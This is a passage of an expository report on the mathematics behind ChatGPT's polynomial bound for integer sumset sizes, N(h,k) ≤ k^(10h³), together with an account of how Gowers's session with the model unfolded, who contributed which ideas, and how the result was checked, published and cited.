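Each step is smaller than the total range of the adjustment in the row above. By Rajagopal's lemma, the construction therefore leaves no size out. The finest adjustment covers an unbroken run of sizes. One step of the next adjustment shifts this run by less than its length, so the two runs overlap and form a longer one. Repeating the argument for each row gives one unbroken run for every value of b.

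Both kinds of series are necessary. With only S, the adjustment with m = 4 could remove at most about 10⁹ sums, while a single step with m = 3 would remove about 10¹⁰, so the sizes in between would not be covered. The quadratic losses of T cover them.

The runs for neighbouring values of b also meet, because a progression of b − 1 elements together with a point too far away to interfere has the same sumset sizes as that progression joined to one filler element. The run for b therefore starts at a size that is also in the run for b − 1. When b = 3, the whole set can be a B_h set, which gives the maximum sumset size. At the largest values of b, the dense component contains almost all the elements, and for large k the sizes are low enough to meet those from the separate construction for smaller sizes.

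The argument proves that a suitable set exists for every size but does not identify the parameters that produce it, which is why Rajagopal describes his proof as nonconstructive. Bounding N(h,k) requires only knowing how large the integers in the construction can be.

### Why the integers become so large

In the example with c = 10¹⁰, the series S with m = 3 can have a billion elements. Its largest element is then a power of 3 with about 477 million digits, whereas the hundredth power of 10¹⁰ has only 1,001. Rajagopal's construction therefore also gives an exponential bound on N(h,k), but by a different route from Nathanson's.

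The filler is easy to improve. It only has to be a B_h set, and mathematicians have known compact B_h sets since the 1960s, so the substitution that worked for two-fold sums works here too. But S and T can't be replaced with compact B_h sets, because the fine adjustments depend on S and T failing to be B_h sets in a controlled way.

S also cannot be fitted into a shorter interval while keeping its relations. Suppose another set of integers has the same relations among four-fold sums as S with m = 4, and shift it so that the element corresponding to 0 is again 0. The element corresponding to 4 must then be four times the one corresponding to 1, and each later element must be four times the one before it. The new set is therefore a multiple of S, possibly with the signs reversed, and its diameter is at least as large. The relations of T among five-fold sums force exponential growth in the same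 way. Any method that preserves all the relations of the original set, as Nathanson's multiplication of remainders does, therefore cannot give a polynomial bound for these sets.

A polynomial bound requires sets that lose similar numbers of sums at the same stages but whose relations do not form one long chain. ChatGPT replaced S and T with the sets G and H, which have this property.

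## How ChatGPT reached a polynomial bound

ChatGPT arrived at G and H in two steps. In the first, it lowered the upper bound on N(h,k) from exponential in k to exponential in k^α, for any α greater than 1/2. In his section of Gowers's post, Rajagopal calls this a routine modification of his own work. His construction shows where such a modification was possible.

With a compact B_h set as filler, the size of the integers depends on how many elements S and T can have. In a sparse part of c elements, the limits are about c^0.9 for S and c^0.8 for T. Rajagopal had picked these exponents arbitrarily, and both can be lowered almost to 1/2. For c = 10¹⁰ and m = 3, lowering the exponent for S from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the longest S from a billion elements to a million, and its largest element from about 477 million digits to about 477,000.

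The exponents cannot go below 1/2 because the losses from T have to fill the gaps between the losses from S. In four-fold sums, one more element in S with m = 3 removes about c sums. T with m = 3 has to cover the sizes in between and loses about t²/2 sums if it has t elements, so t has to be at least of the order of √c. A geometric series of that length contains a number with about √c/2 digits, so ChatGPT could improve the bound further only by giving up geometric series.

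### Cutting the chain

The second step is easiest to see in a small example. The set {0, 1, 3, 9, 27} is the series S with m = 3 and five elements. There are 35 ways to select three of its elements with repetition, but only 32 different sums, because of three relations:

- 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 + 0 + 0
- 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 + 0 + 0
- 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 + 0 + 0

Replacing 9 by 10 and 27 by 30 gives the set {0, 1, 3, 10, 30}, which has 33 three-fold sums. The first relation still holds and the third becomes 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 + 0 + 0, but the second, which related 9 to 3, no longer holds.

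The new set consists of 0 and two pairs, {1, 3} and {10, 30}. In each pair, the second number must be three times the first, but one pair doesn't determine the next. The first numbers can therefore be close together, as long as they produce no accidental relations.

ChatGPT's general construction takes a set U = {u₁, ..., u_r} of such first numbers and multiplies each of them by m:

- G = {0, u₁, ..., u_r, mu₁, ..., mu_r}
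- H = {u₁, ..., u_r, mu₁, ..., mu_r}

G replaces S and H replaces T. The largest element of G or H is only m times the largest element of U, so if U fits in a small interval, G and H do too. Rajagopal describes the result as "half a geometric series squeezed into a polynomial interval", which he finds counterintuitive. A geometric series with ℓ elements has about ℓ relations of the form "m copies of x equal y", and G and H have about ℓ/2.

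### What U has to satisfy

To rule out accidental relations, ChatGPT required U to be h²-dissociated. This means that two sums, each of at most h² elements of U, are equal only if they use the same elements the same number of times.

The number h² arises because each element of G has the form mu, with u in U and m at most h. A sum of h elements of G is therefore a sum of at most h² elements of U. If two such sums are equal, both must contain the same total number of copies of each u. They can differ only in how they make up that total, with one using m separate copies of u where the other uses the single element mu. Every relation in G and H comes from such exchanges.

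The definition also covers sums of different lengths. This matters because a B_h set only requires sums with the same number of summands to be distinct, so it could contain elements with u₁ + u₂ = u₃. In G, adding 0 to the right-hand side would then give an unwanted relation with two summands on each side.

The case h = 3 requires a 9-dissociated set. The set {1, 10} qualifies because it takes ten 1s to make 10, while {1, 9} just fails because nine 1s make 9. For m = 3, the construction turns U = {1, 9} into the geometric series {0, 1, 3, 9, 27} and U = {1, 2} into {0, 1, 2, 3, 6}, which has only 17 three-fold sums.

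In the small example, the new set is actually slightly larger than the old one, with a maximum of 30 instead of 27. The advantage appears only as the sets grow. With 2r + 1 elements and m = 3, the largest element of S is 3^(2r−1). For h = 3, Rajagopal's estimate for the diameter of U is about r⁹, so the largest element of G is roughly 3r⁹:

| r | Number of elements | Largest element of S | Largest element of G, roughly |
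|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 20 | 41 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 201 | 9 × 10⁹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

### Why half the relations are enough

Rajagopal's proof relies on four properties of S and T, and G and H have all four in a slightly weaker form. Here ℓ is the number of elements in each set, and a loss is the number of selections minus the number of distinct sums.

| Property | Geometric series | ChatGPT's sets |
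|---|---|---|
| (a) No coincidences among sums of m − 1 elements | S is a B_(m−1) set | G is a B_(m−1) set |
| (b) Linear loss among sums of m elements | S loses ℓ − 2 | G loses (ℓ − 1)/2 |
| (c) No coincidences among sums of m elements | T is a B_m set | H is a B_m set |
| (d) Quadratic loss among sums of m + 1 elements | T loses (ℓ − 1)(ℓ − 2)/2 | H loses ℓ(ℓ − 2)/8 |

G's losses come from the relations in which m copies of u equal mu plus m − 1 zeros, one for each element of U. In H, as in T, two opposite exchanges must balance. For example, m = 3 and U = {1, 10} give 1 + 1 + 1 + 30 = 3 + 10 + 10 + 10. This is the only coincidence among the four-fold sums of {1, 3, 10, 30}, which has 34 distinct sums out of a possible 35. The corresponding series {1, 3, 9, 27} has 32. In general, H has one such relation for each pair of elements of U, so its loss is quadratic.

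The properties matter because, as with S and T, the number of sums lost to a relation depends mostly on how many summands the relation has. Awan, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in the Most Frequent Sizes of Integer Sumsets*, give the exact loss for a set of k integers with a single relation. If the relation has s summands on each side, the set loses C(h−s+k−1, k−1) of its h-fold sums, one for each way of adding the same h − s further elements to both sides. Properties (a) and (c) ensure that the new relations have the same number of summands as the old ones, and (b) and (d) ensure that there are enough of them.

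G also resembles S in the generating function that records its sumset sizes. For S, this function is (1 − zᵐ)^(ℓ−2)/(1 − z)^ℓ. Up to the term in zʰ, the function for G is the same except that the exponent ℓ − 2 is replaced by (ℓ − 1)/2.

Rajagopal's argument that no size is left out requires the finest adjustment to change the total by exactly one sum. For four-fold sums, this adjustment now adds a pair u and 4u to G with m = 4. It uses two elements of the filler where S used one, but it still adds just one relation with four summands and lowers the total by one sum.

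The coarser adjustments only need the right order of magnitude. With 10⁸ elements, T with m = 3 loses about 5 × 10¹⁵ four-fold sums, and H loses about 10¹⁵. For c = 10¹⁰, these losses have to cover a step of about 10¹⁰, so H's loss is more than large enough. Rajagopal says that, given the generating functions of G and H, the rest of ChatGPT's proof is almost identical to his.

One could also keep more than half of the relations. The set {0} ∪ U ∪ mU ∪ m²U consists of 0 and three-element chains with two links each, so it keeps about two thirds of them. Its diameter is still polynomial if U is dissociated to a higher order, but the proof doesn't need the additional relations.

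### How to build U

Dissociated sets of polynomial diameter are not hard to find. One can choose the elements one at a time, as with two-fold sums, and a similar count of the unsuitable numbers gives a diameter of at most order r^(2h²−1).

In an appendix to the post, Rajagopal gives a more compact construction, which he adapted from one that Bose and Chowla published in the early 1960s for B_h sets. It uses a finite field, a finite system of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Write n for h². The construction goes as follows:

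1. Choose a prime p greater than r and take the field with p^(n+1) elements. It contains the p remainders 0, 1, ..., p − 1 and an element θ whose powers run through all the nonzero elements.
2. Let U consist of the exponents a for which θᵃ equals θ plus one of the p remainders. There are p of them, all below p^(n+1).
3. Suppose two sums of at most n elements of U are equal. Adding exponents corresponds to multiplying powers, so two products of factors of the form θ + x are equal, where each x is one of the remainders.
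4. Multiplied out, both products are polynomials in θ of degree at most n. But θ satisfies no nonzero polynomial equation of degree n or less with coefficients among the remainders, so the two polynomials must be the same.
5. A polynomial factors in only one way. The factors on both sides therefore agree, and so do the elements of U they came from.

For p = 5 and n = 2, one choice of θ gives U = {1, 76, 96, 103, 119}. There are 20 ways to pick one or two of these numbers, allowing repeats, and all 20 sums are different.

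The original construction for B_h sets uses a field with p^h elements. Allowing sums of different lengths requires one more power of p, so the diameter here is about r^(h²+1), slightly more than the r^(h²) that Rajagopal quotes. With this correction, the entry for G at r = 20 in the table above becomes about 10¹⁴, still far below 4 × 10¹⁸.

In its own text, ChatGPT uses a less efficient construction based on a moment curve, which consists of the points (x, x², ..., xⁿ). Adding several of these points gives the sum of the numbers x, the sum of their squares and so on up to the sum of their nth powers. These sums determine the numbers if there are at most n of them and none is 0. Reading the coordinates as digits then turns the points into integers. In the simplest version, the diameter grows like r^(n(n+1)/2), which for h = 3 is r⁴⁵ instead of about r¹⁰. Rajagopal sees no particular reason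 for the model's choice, and it makes no difference when the bound only has to be polynomial.

### The number of parameters

The final sets have 2h − 2 components: the dense core, G for each m from 3 to h, H for each m from 2 to h − 1, and a compact B_h set as filler. For four-fold sums this makes six components, including two versions of G and two of H.

Rajagopal's count shows that the parameters allow barely enough combinations to reach all the sizes, of which there are on the order of kʰ. The number of elements in the core and the position of its extra point can each take on the order of k values. The number of pairs in each of the 2h − 4 sets G and H can take about k^α values. This gives k^(2 + α(2h−4)) combinations, which is exactly kʰ for α = 1/2. If α is only slightly above 1/2, the construction therefore needs every parameter. For h = 4, four parameters have about √k values and two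 have about k. Removing one of the four would leave only about k^3.5 combinations for roughly k⁴/24 sizes.

### From the components to k^(10h³)

Rajagopal worked out an explicit exponent from ChatGPT's construction. He uses a loose upper bound of k^(2h²) on the diameter of U, so every component lies between 0 and M, where M is at most h·k^(2h²).

He then joins the components as in his own paper, using two coordinates for each component and 4h − 4 in total, and reads the coordinates as digits in a base greater than hM. Nathanson's July 2026 note contains a short proof that reading them this way preserves the sumset sizes.

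The resulting integers are at most M^(4h−4), apart from a factor that depends only on h. The power of k in this is 2h² × (4h − 4) = 8h³ − 8h². Rajagopal rounds the exponent up to 10h³, which absorbs the constant factors once k is large enough:

N(h,k) ≤ k^(10h³) for all sufficiently large k.

### How loose the bound is

For four-fold sums, the exponent 10h³ is 640. Much of this is rounding and convenience, since the calculation itself gives 8h³ − 8h² = 384. Three further economies are easy to make:

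- The coordinates that mark where an element came from never exceed h in a sum, so they need only small digits. Half of the coordinates then contribute nothing but a constant factor.
- Each U needs only slightly more than √k elements, because α can be close to 1/2.
- With the finite-field construction, the diameter of such a U is then about k^8.5 instead of k³².

The four sets G and H together contribute 34 to the exponent, the filler 4 and the core 1, for a total just above 39. Rajagopal did not try to optimise the exponent and did not need to in order to show that the bound is polynomial.

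For sets of moderate size, k⁶⁴⁰ is a worse bound than the old exponential ones. For 100 integers and h = 4, the counting argument from the background section gives a lower bound of about 1.1 million on N(4,100). The exponential upper bound that Nathanson published in 2025, 4(8h)ᵏ⁻¹, has 150 digits, while 100⁶⁴⁰ has 1,281. The polynomial bound becomes smaller than that exponential only at about k = 1,330, and smaller than the sharper one in Nathanson's March 2026 paper, 4(4h)ᵏ⁻¹, at about k = 1,720.

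*Iterated-sumset spectra* (Shin, 2026) has since improved the general bound to about (k − 2)hᵏ⁻². The new bound is still exponential in k for fixed h, but it moves the crossover to about 3,800.

None of these crossovers has much practical meaning, because the proof of the polynomial bound works only for sufficiently large k. Rajagopal says that ChatGPT's construction needs k to be large for the same reasons as his own, whose threshold for h = 4 has 97 digits. ChatGPT's theorem therefore describes the rate of growth and gives no usable estimate for any set small enough to write down.

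### What the true growth rate might be

The lower bound on N(h,k) for fixed h is still of the order of kʰ, so for four-fold sums the exponent lies between 4 and 640. The improvements above reduce the upper limit to about 40. Rajagopal writes that the true value is unknown.

The lower bound comes from the maximum sumset size alone, which forces the set to be a B_h set. B_h sets with diameter of order kʰ exist, so the maximum does not require a larger order. Neither do the sizes at the lower end, since Rajagopal's separate sets for them stay within that range. If N(h,k) grows faster than kʰ, some size in between must require it. With two summands, no size in between does, and N(2,k) is quadratic.

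An intermediate size can require a larger diameter than the maximum size. Zhang (2026) determined N(h,4) for every h ≥ 2 in *Exact diameter compression for four-point sumset cardinalities*. Up to h = 10, no size requires a larger diameter than the maximum. At h = 11, four integers can have up to 364 sums, and a set of diameter 79 achieves this, but any set with exactly 347 sums has diameter at least 80. As h grows, the size 17 below the maximum comes to require about twice the diameter that the maximum does.

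That is only a factor of two, and it concerns sets of four integers as the number of summands grows. ChatGPT's theorem fixes the number of summands, h, and lets the number of integers, k, grow. For fixed k, Shin proved that N(h,k) grows like h^(k−2). For fixed h, the upper bound Shin cited in September 2026 was still Rajagopal's k^(10h³).

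## The session: prompts, times and who contributed what

Gowers recorded to the second how long ChatGPT took for most of its answers. His post paraphrases his requests and gives them in order. Everything in this table happened within little more than a week, including the reading people did in between.

| Request or event | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gowers asks for a better bound for two-fold sums | A construction with a quadratic bound | 17 min 5 s |
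| He asks for the argument as a preprint | A text, which he then checks | 2 min 23 s |
| He asks for the same with restricted sumsets, and for a joint write-up | A single note with both results | Not given |
| He asks what the model can do for general h | A bound exponential in k^α, for any α above 1/2 | 16 min 41 s |
| He asks for a preprint of this too | The first many-fold preprint | 47 min 39 s |
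| He sends it to Nathanson, who forwards it to Rajagopal | Rajagopal thinks it looks correct | Not given |
| Gowers asks for a polynomial bound | An outline, with two technical statements still to check | 13 min 33 s |
| He asks the model to check them | The model reports that it has done so | 9 min 12 s |
| He asks for a preprint | The final text | 31 min 40 s |
| Rajagopal reads it | He calls it almost certainly correct | Not given |

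The five timed steps on many-fold sums total 1 hour, 58 minutes and 45 seconds, which matches the "under two hours" in Gowers's assessment near the end of the post. In his opening paragraph he says "an hour or so", which fits the 54 minutes and 25 seconds the model took for the last three answers, from the request for a polynomial bound to the finished text. Rajagopal seems to mean the same three answers when he writes that ChatGPT needed less than an hour to find and prove its idea.

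Before the work timed by the shorter figure, the model had already spent more than an hour adapting Rajagopal's construction once and writing out the result in full. The longer figure is therefore the better one for comparing the model with a student who has never seen Rajagopal's paper.

ChatGPT spent two thirds of its time on many-fold sums producing the two write-ups. The first took almost three times as long as finding the argument it presents. Filling in the details of an outline is part of proving a theorem, so the time taken to prove the polynomial bound should include the last write-up as well as the 22 minutes and 45 seconds before it began. ChatGPT also did more computation than the elapsed time suggests, because the Pro setting works on several attempts in parallel.

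None of these totals include human time. Gowers spent an unspecified amount of time convincing himself that the two-fold argument was correct. He did not do the same for the first many-fold preprint because he would have had to read Rajagopal's paper carefully first.

### What Gowers asked for

The post describes nine requests. Four were about presentation. For example, Gowers found the model's first answer slightly rambling and asked for a LaTeX file in the style of a typical mathematical preprint. In another request, he told the model to check the two statements it had flagged as unchecked. The other four set mathematical goals: a better bound for two-fold sums, the same for restricted sumsets, some result for general h, and finally a polynomial bound for general h.

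Gowers says that he did nothing clever with the prompts, and he offers some evidence for this. When he wrote the post, he still did not know how to get around what he thought was the main difficulty in the general case, and Rajagopal later told him that the difficulty lay elsewhere. Gowers was therefore not in a good position to steer the model through the problem.

Gowers's requests nevertheless affected the outcome. When he asked what the model could do for general h, it returned the weaker bound, and it produced a polynomial one only after he asked for it. It then stopped again with two statements unchecked. Telling it to continue required no knowledge of sumsets, and a short script could have sent the last two requests. Setting a polynomial bound as the goal took a little more judgment, but Nathanson had already asked for one in the two-fold case.

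Gowers's expertise mattered more before the session than during it, because he chose a kind of paper likely to contain some fairly easy problems, and then chose particular problems from it. He writes in the post that he tried "a selection" of Nathanson's eleven questions. He reports success on both parts of the first and on the seventh, but doesn't say whether he tried any others.

Gowers also knew whom to ask. He sent a draft to the mathematician who posed the problem and, within days, had an opinion on it from the person who knew the underlying construction best, which few ChatGPT users could have done.

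### Where the parts of the proof came from

The polynomial bound combines work by several people with work by the model:

| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| The question of how large the integers have to be | Nathanson |
| The complete list of sizes to reach, for large k | Rajagopal |
| Sets for the smaller sizes | Rajagopal; ChatGPT's text notes that their elements are already polynomial in k |
| Disjoint unions, and generating functions to keep track of sumset sizes | Rajagopal |
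| Geometric series for the fine adjustments | Rajagopal |
| The question whether much smaller numbers could do the same job | Rajagopal, through Gowers |
| The sets G and H, built from a dissociated set | ChatGPT |
| The proof that no size is left out | Rajagopal's argument, which ChatGPT adapted to G and H |
| The explicit bound k^(10h³) | Rajagopal, from ChatGPT's construction |

In an appendix to Gowers's post, Rajagopal says that Section 5 of the model's preprint corresponds to his own paper's treatment of the smaller sizes, and Sections 2, 3, 4 and 6 to its treatment of the larger ones. Section 3 contains the dissociated set and the calculations for G and H. In outline, the preprint is Rajagopal's proof with different sets, and those sets make the bound polynomial.

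Gowers slightly misattributes one result. He writes that Rajagopal had proved an exponential dependence on k, and The Decoder repeats this. Rajagopal's theorem is about which sizes occur, and *Possible Sizes of Sumsets* credits the exponential bound on N(h,k) to Nathanson. Rajagopal's sets do imply an exponential bound, but they were useful to the model because, unlike Nathanson's argument, they left open the possibility of a polynomial bound.

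Later work credits the explicit exponent to Rajagopal. The entry in Shin's reference list attributes the appendix containing it to Rajagopal and mentions ChatGPT only in the title of the post.

Rajagopal developed his framework during a supervised summer project. In his acknowledgments he thanks Noah Kravitz, who had also worked with Nathanson on the exponential bound, for suggesting the project, advising him throughout and giving "countless pieces" of detailed feedback. He also thanks the mathematicians Daniel Zhu and Carl Schildkraut for many suggestions. The model started from the finished framework and from a paper in which Nathanson summarises Rajagopal's main results and calls one of them beautiful.

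### Rajagopal's question to the model

In his numbered list of events, Gowers writes only that ChatGPT and Rajagopal both "speculated a little" about how to reach a polynomial bound before Gowers asked for one. Rajagopal writes in his section of the post that he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether there are sets with sumset sizes similar to those of his geometric series S and T, but with elements that are only polynomially large. He had no idea whether this was possible, or how to begin constructing such sets. He presents G and H as the model's answer.

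Neither of them says when Gowers passed the question on, or in what words. But Rajagopal writes in his published paper that ChatGPT optimised his constructions "with light prompting from Timothy Gowers and the author", meaning himself.

A question like this can save a lot of searching. Nathanson's seventh problem states only a goal, better bounds, so someone who starts there must first choose a method. Nathanson's own method is a natural choice, but it doesn't work. Someone who chooses Rajagopal's construction instead must work out which of its many parts prevent a better bound, and then see that shortening S and T is not enough.

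Rajagopal skips all of these steps in the question by identifying S and T as the obstacle, proposing to replace them while keeping the rest of the proof, and saying what the replacements should have in common with the originals. For S with m = 4, the remaining task is roughly to find ℓ integers, none larger than some fixed power of ℓ, whose three-fold sums are all different and whose four-fold sums coincide about ℓ times. A mathematician could work on this without knowing what R(h,k) is.

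However, the question does not specify how similar the sumset sizes have to be, which is much of the difficulty. A perfect imitation of S is impossible, so the model had to find a looser one that was still good enough for the proof. The question, as Rajagopal reports it, does not include the idea of keeping only about half the relations or the use of a dissociated set.

He had spent a summer working with these sets, so his admission that he didn't know where to begin is good evidence that the remaining problem was not trivial. It is weaker evidence that the problem was very hard, because he may not have spent long on it before the model answered it. The first contact with him that Gowers mentions came after the first many-fold preprint, and the whole trial lasted little more than a week.

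It is also unclear how much the model needed the question. Its first improvement shortened S and T, so it had probably already identified them as the obstacle. It had also speculated on its own about the next step. Rajagopal's question added little if the model had already proposed replacing the series, but it may have determined whether the model succeeded if it was considering some other approach.

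One could test this by giving GPT-5.5 Pro the papers by Nathanson and Rajagopal in a fresh conversation and asking for a polynomial bound with no further hint. Several runs would be better than one. The model would need to work offline and use the version of Rajagopal's paper that predates the trial, because the post now contains the answer and the published paper points to it.

### "Zero human help"

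Gowers says three times in the post that he himself made no significant mathematical contribution. In the opening paragraph he says there was "no serious mathematical input from me", and he later says twice that his input was zero. This is believable, and nothing in Rajagopal's account contradicts it. The question Gowers passed on was mathematical input, but it came from someone else.

The Decoder's headline describes this as a result obtained "with zero human help", which rules out help from anyone. The article itself is more careful, explaining that Rajagopal had done the earlier work and reporting his view that the first improvement was routine. But it omits his question to the model, so readers can't tell that the headline is wrong about the polynomial bound.

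The article may also give the model too little credit by stating that Gowers gave ChatGPT Rajagopal's paper. Gowers writes only that Nathanson's paper mentions Rajagopal's paper and that the model's task was to see whether it could tighten Rajagopal's argument. He does not say whether he supplied the paper or left the model to find it.

In *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, the mathematician Haggstrom considered the result very close to a milestone he suggested in March 2023, that an AI should "independently write a passable PhD dissertation in mathematics". He notes that the model built on Rajagopal's work. This alone does not make the work less independent, as doctoral students build on other people's papers too. The guidance during the session is more relevant to independence, because people chose the problems, decided that a polynomial bound was worth attempting, and asked at some point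 whether a particular kind of set might exist.

A good supervisor does all of these things, and the theorem is still considered the student's. Kravitz suggested the topic of Rajagopal's paper and advised him throughout, but Rajagopal is its sole author. By that standard the polynomial bound is ChatGPT's result. But it would be odd to say that either Rajagopal or the model had zero human help, even though the model seems to have had much less than he did.

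The polynomial bound was the most original result of the session and the one compared with a PhD chapter, but it is also the only result for which either account describes a person making a mathematical suggestion during the session. The headline's credit to ChatGPT fits the other results better, though they were easier. For two-fold sums, Gowers gave ChatGPT Nathanson's question and had a best-possible answer 17 minutes later, which used a more efficient Sidon set. For many-fold sums, the first improvement was what Rajagopal calls a routine modification. It relied on his paper but apparently not on his help, as neither account mentions any advice from him before it.

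## How the proof was checked, published and used

Gowers checked the two-fold argument himself. He does not mention a separate check of the restricted version, which differs little from the two-fold one. For the many-fold results he relied on Rajagopal. Rajagopal judged the final text "almost certainly correct", and Gowers took this to apply to the ideas as well as the individual lines.

Understanding why a construction should work helps a reader catch a false step that looks plausible when checked line by line. Rajagopal had that understanding, since G and H do the job that his own geometric series had done. To derive the explicit bound, he also had to track the size of the integers through the whole construction. This tested the central claim, that the integers stay polynomial in k, separately from ChatGPT's write-up.

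However, Rajagopal is the only person the post describes as having read the final text, and he had at most about a week to read it before the post appeared. He also had a stake in the result, which extends his own work.

Readers can test the new ingredient in small cases. For four-fold sums, U = {1, 17} is sufficiently dissociated, because it takes seventeen 1s to make 17 and the definition allows only sixteen. With m = 4, this gives G = {0, 1, 4, 17, 68}. There are 70 ways to select four elements of G with repetition, and the formula predicts a loss of two sums, one for each element of U. A few lines of code can confirm that 68 distinct sums remain.

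Such experiments cannot test the complete theorem. It applies only to sets far too large to list, so a computer search would never reveal a mistake in the argument that no size is left out. Someone would have to find it by reading or formalising the proof.

### No formal proof

No version of the polynomial bound in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, appears to be public. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language that lets a program of this kind check every step.

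A complete formalisation would have to cover more than ChatGPT's additions. N(h,k) concerns every size that occurs, so the proof must also show that the sizes in the gaps do not occur. Rajagopal does this with Lev's 1996 theorem, so a formalisation would have to include that theorem, the disjoint unions and the construction for the smaller sizes.

By autumn 2026, formalising the proof no longer looked forbiddingly laborious. A post of 9 September on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Anthropic had formalised the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean the week before, and that this "hardly caused a stir". According to the post, mathematicians no longer need to write Lean code themselves because AI can generate it. The absence of a formal proof of the sumset bound is therefore more likely due to a lack of demand than to great difficulty.

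The same post describes a new use of Lean as a time-stamp, in which mathematicians publish a formal proof to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form that others can follow. The polynomial bound, by contrast, has an unusually clear explanation by an expert, but checking its correctness still depends on human judgment.

### Where to put an AI-written proof

Gowers was unsure what to do with the preprint. He thought a human mathematician could definitely have published the result, so it would be wrong to call it AI slop. But he saw no point in sending it to a journal, because anyone could already read it for free and nobody needed credit for it except Rajagopal, for the framework. The obvious alternative was arXiv, where most mathematicians post their papers before journal review. But he understood that it had a policy against accepting AI-written content, which made good sense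 to him.

The actual policy is less strict. It requires authors to report any significant use of generative AI and not to list an AI tool as an author, and it holds each of them fully responsible for everything in the paper, however they produced it. It does not ban AI-written text, but a person has to be named as the author and take responsibility for the paper. Gowers had not checked the many-fold proof and said that he had contributed no mathematics to it. Rajagopal could vouch for the proof but had not written it. Gowers was wrong about the rule, but he had a point about this text, which has no human author in the usual sense.

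Rajagopal could have avoided this problem by writing his own paper about the polynomial bound, explaining G and H in it, and disclosing that they came from ChatGPT. His guest section and appendices already contain much of what such a paper would need.

arXiv's enforcement became stricter soon afterwards. On 14 May, six days after Gowers's post, Thomas Dietterich of its moderation team announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI output. Maruccia (2026) gives the example of a chatbot's leftover offer to make further changes. In an interview with CERN Courier (2026) in July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", which includes references to papers that do not exist. The magazine describes the ban as enforcement of existing standards and not as a new rule. It is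 aimed at authors who have not read what they submit, so a preprint that Rajagopal had gone through carefully would have had little to fear from it.

A later arXiv rule has more bearing on results like this one because it limits the number of papers regardless of quality. Since 1 October 2026, each author may submit only two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 in September 2024, and that they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. Gowers's trial produced two results worth posting in little more than a week, the note on two-fold sums and the polynomial bound, which would have used up one author's monthly allowance under the new rule.

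### The proposed repository

Gowers suggested that AI-produced results might have their own repository. Moderators would admit a result only if a human mathematician had certified it as correct or, better still, someone had formalised it in a proof assistant. He thought that a result should perhaps also have to answer a question from a human-written paper. He didn't want moderation to create vast amounts of work, and he saw obvious dangers in handing that work to AI.

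The polynomial bound would probably qualify. Rajagopal could certify it, if "almost certainly" is good enough, and the question comes from Nathanson's paper. But the last condition might not filter out much. In his seventh problem, Nathanson asks only for better bounds, so a slightly smaller constant in the exponential bound would also count as an answer.

Human certification is the harder condition to meet at scale, because models can produce proofs much faster than specialists can check them, and most AI-written proofs will not have a reader as well prepared and willing as Rajagopal.

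Formal proof would ease this problem. It would also avoid most of the danger Gowers saw in AI moderators, because the part of Lean that checks a proof is an ordinary program that rejects a faulty step whether a person or a model wrote it. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and decide whether the theorem is worth including.

In the meantime, Gowers left the preprint available through a link in his post. He hoped that language models had become good enough at searching the literature that anyone interested in Nathanson's problem would find it.

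### How later papers treat the bound

Mathematicians soon began to cite the result from the blog. Rajagopal was the first to cite it in a journal, in *Possible Sizes of Sumsets*, which appeared in *Discrete Analysis* on 16 July 2026. In a remark, he treats the polynomial bound as proved, without the earlier "almost certainly", and refers readers to the blog post for the proof.

The journal received the paper in November 2025, months before the trial, so Rajagopal must have added the remark later. The referees may not have checked ChatGPT's proof, even though the remark appears in the published paper. But the proof relies on Rajagopal's list of possible sizes and his method of reaching them, and publication gives more reason to trust those because they have been through the journal's review.

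Nathanson cites the post in his note of 24 July but doesn't mention the polynomial bound, so the citation shows only that he knew of the post.

Shin provides better evidence of acceptance. Shin, who plays no part in Gowers's account, states without reservation in a survey of earlier work that Rajagopal's appendix gives the bound. The reference list dates Shin's visit to the post to 19 August. By then Rajagopal's paper and Nathanson's note, both of which Shin cites, already pointed to the post, so the visit does not show whether a search by a language model would have found the preprint.

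Specialists thus treat the bound as established, relying on a blog post. But there are few citations, and they may all go back to Rajagopal's one reading of the proof. The citations would be better evidence that the bound is correct if later theorems depended on it, because people who build on a result tend to discover its mistakes. The new theorems in these papers do not depend on the bound, because of the quantities they hold fixed.

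### Points instead of integers

In his note, Nathanson proves that in any number of dimensions, sets of k lattice points (points with integer coordinates) have the same possible sumset sizes as sets of k integers. He then asks whether extra dimensions allow smaller coordinates. Let N_n(h,k) be the smallest N such that k-element sets of points with n integer coordinates between 0 and N achieve every size in R(h,k). He asks whether N_n(h,k) is always at most the nth root of N(h,k).

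The question is relevant to ChatGPT's construction because its sets begin as points with 4h − 4 coordinates. For h = 4, each of the 12 coordinates is at most about 4k³², and the exponent rises to 384 only when the coordinates become the digits of a single integer. The same sets would therefore give a much better-looking bound for 12-dimensional points than for integers.

Shin showed that Nathanson's inequality fails in every dimension from two upwards. A small example in the plane shows how. Since N(2,4) = 6, the inequality would require coordinates no larger than the square root of 6, so they could only be 0, 1 or 2. One of the sizes to achieve is seven two-fold sums, which four points have only when they are evenly spaced on a line. A 3-by-3 grid has no room for four such points.

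### Fixed k and growing h

Shin's main results on N(h,k) are for fixed k and growing h, while ChatGPT's theorem is for fixed h and growing k. The difference is easy to miss because both involve polynomial growth of N(h,k).

Shin's upper bound of about (k − 2)hᵏ⁻² is polynomial in h when k is fixed, but exponential in k. For h = 4 and k = 5, the formula gives 192. Doubling h to 8 raises this to 1,536, eight times as much. Doubling k to 10 instead raises it to 524,288, about 2,700 times as much.

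For fixed k, this settles the order of growth in h. The counting argument for B_h sets gives a lower bound of roughly hᵏ⁻²/(k − 1)! when h is large, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that depends only on k. For four integers, the factor is about 12. For fixed h, the bounds remain far apart as k grows, and ChatGPT's theorem helps in this case.

Shin also uses a different method, which replaces a given set of integers with a set of smaller integers. The same sums of up to h elements are equal in both sets, and the sums are in the same order. Like Nathanson's earlier argument, this method preserves every relation, so it cannot give a polynomial bound in k.

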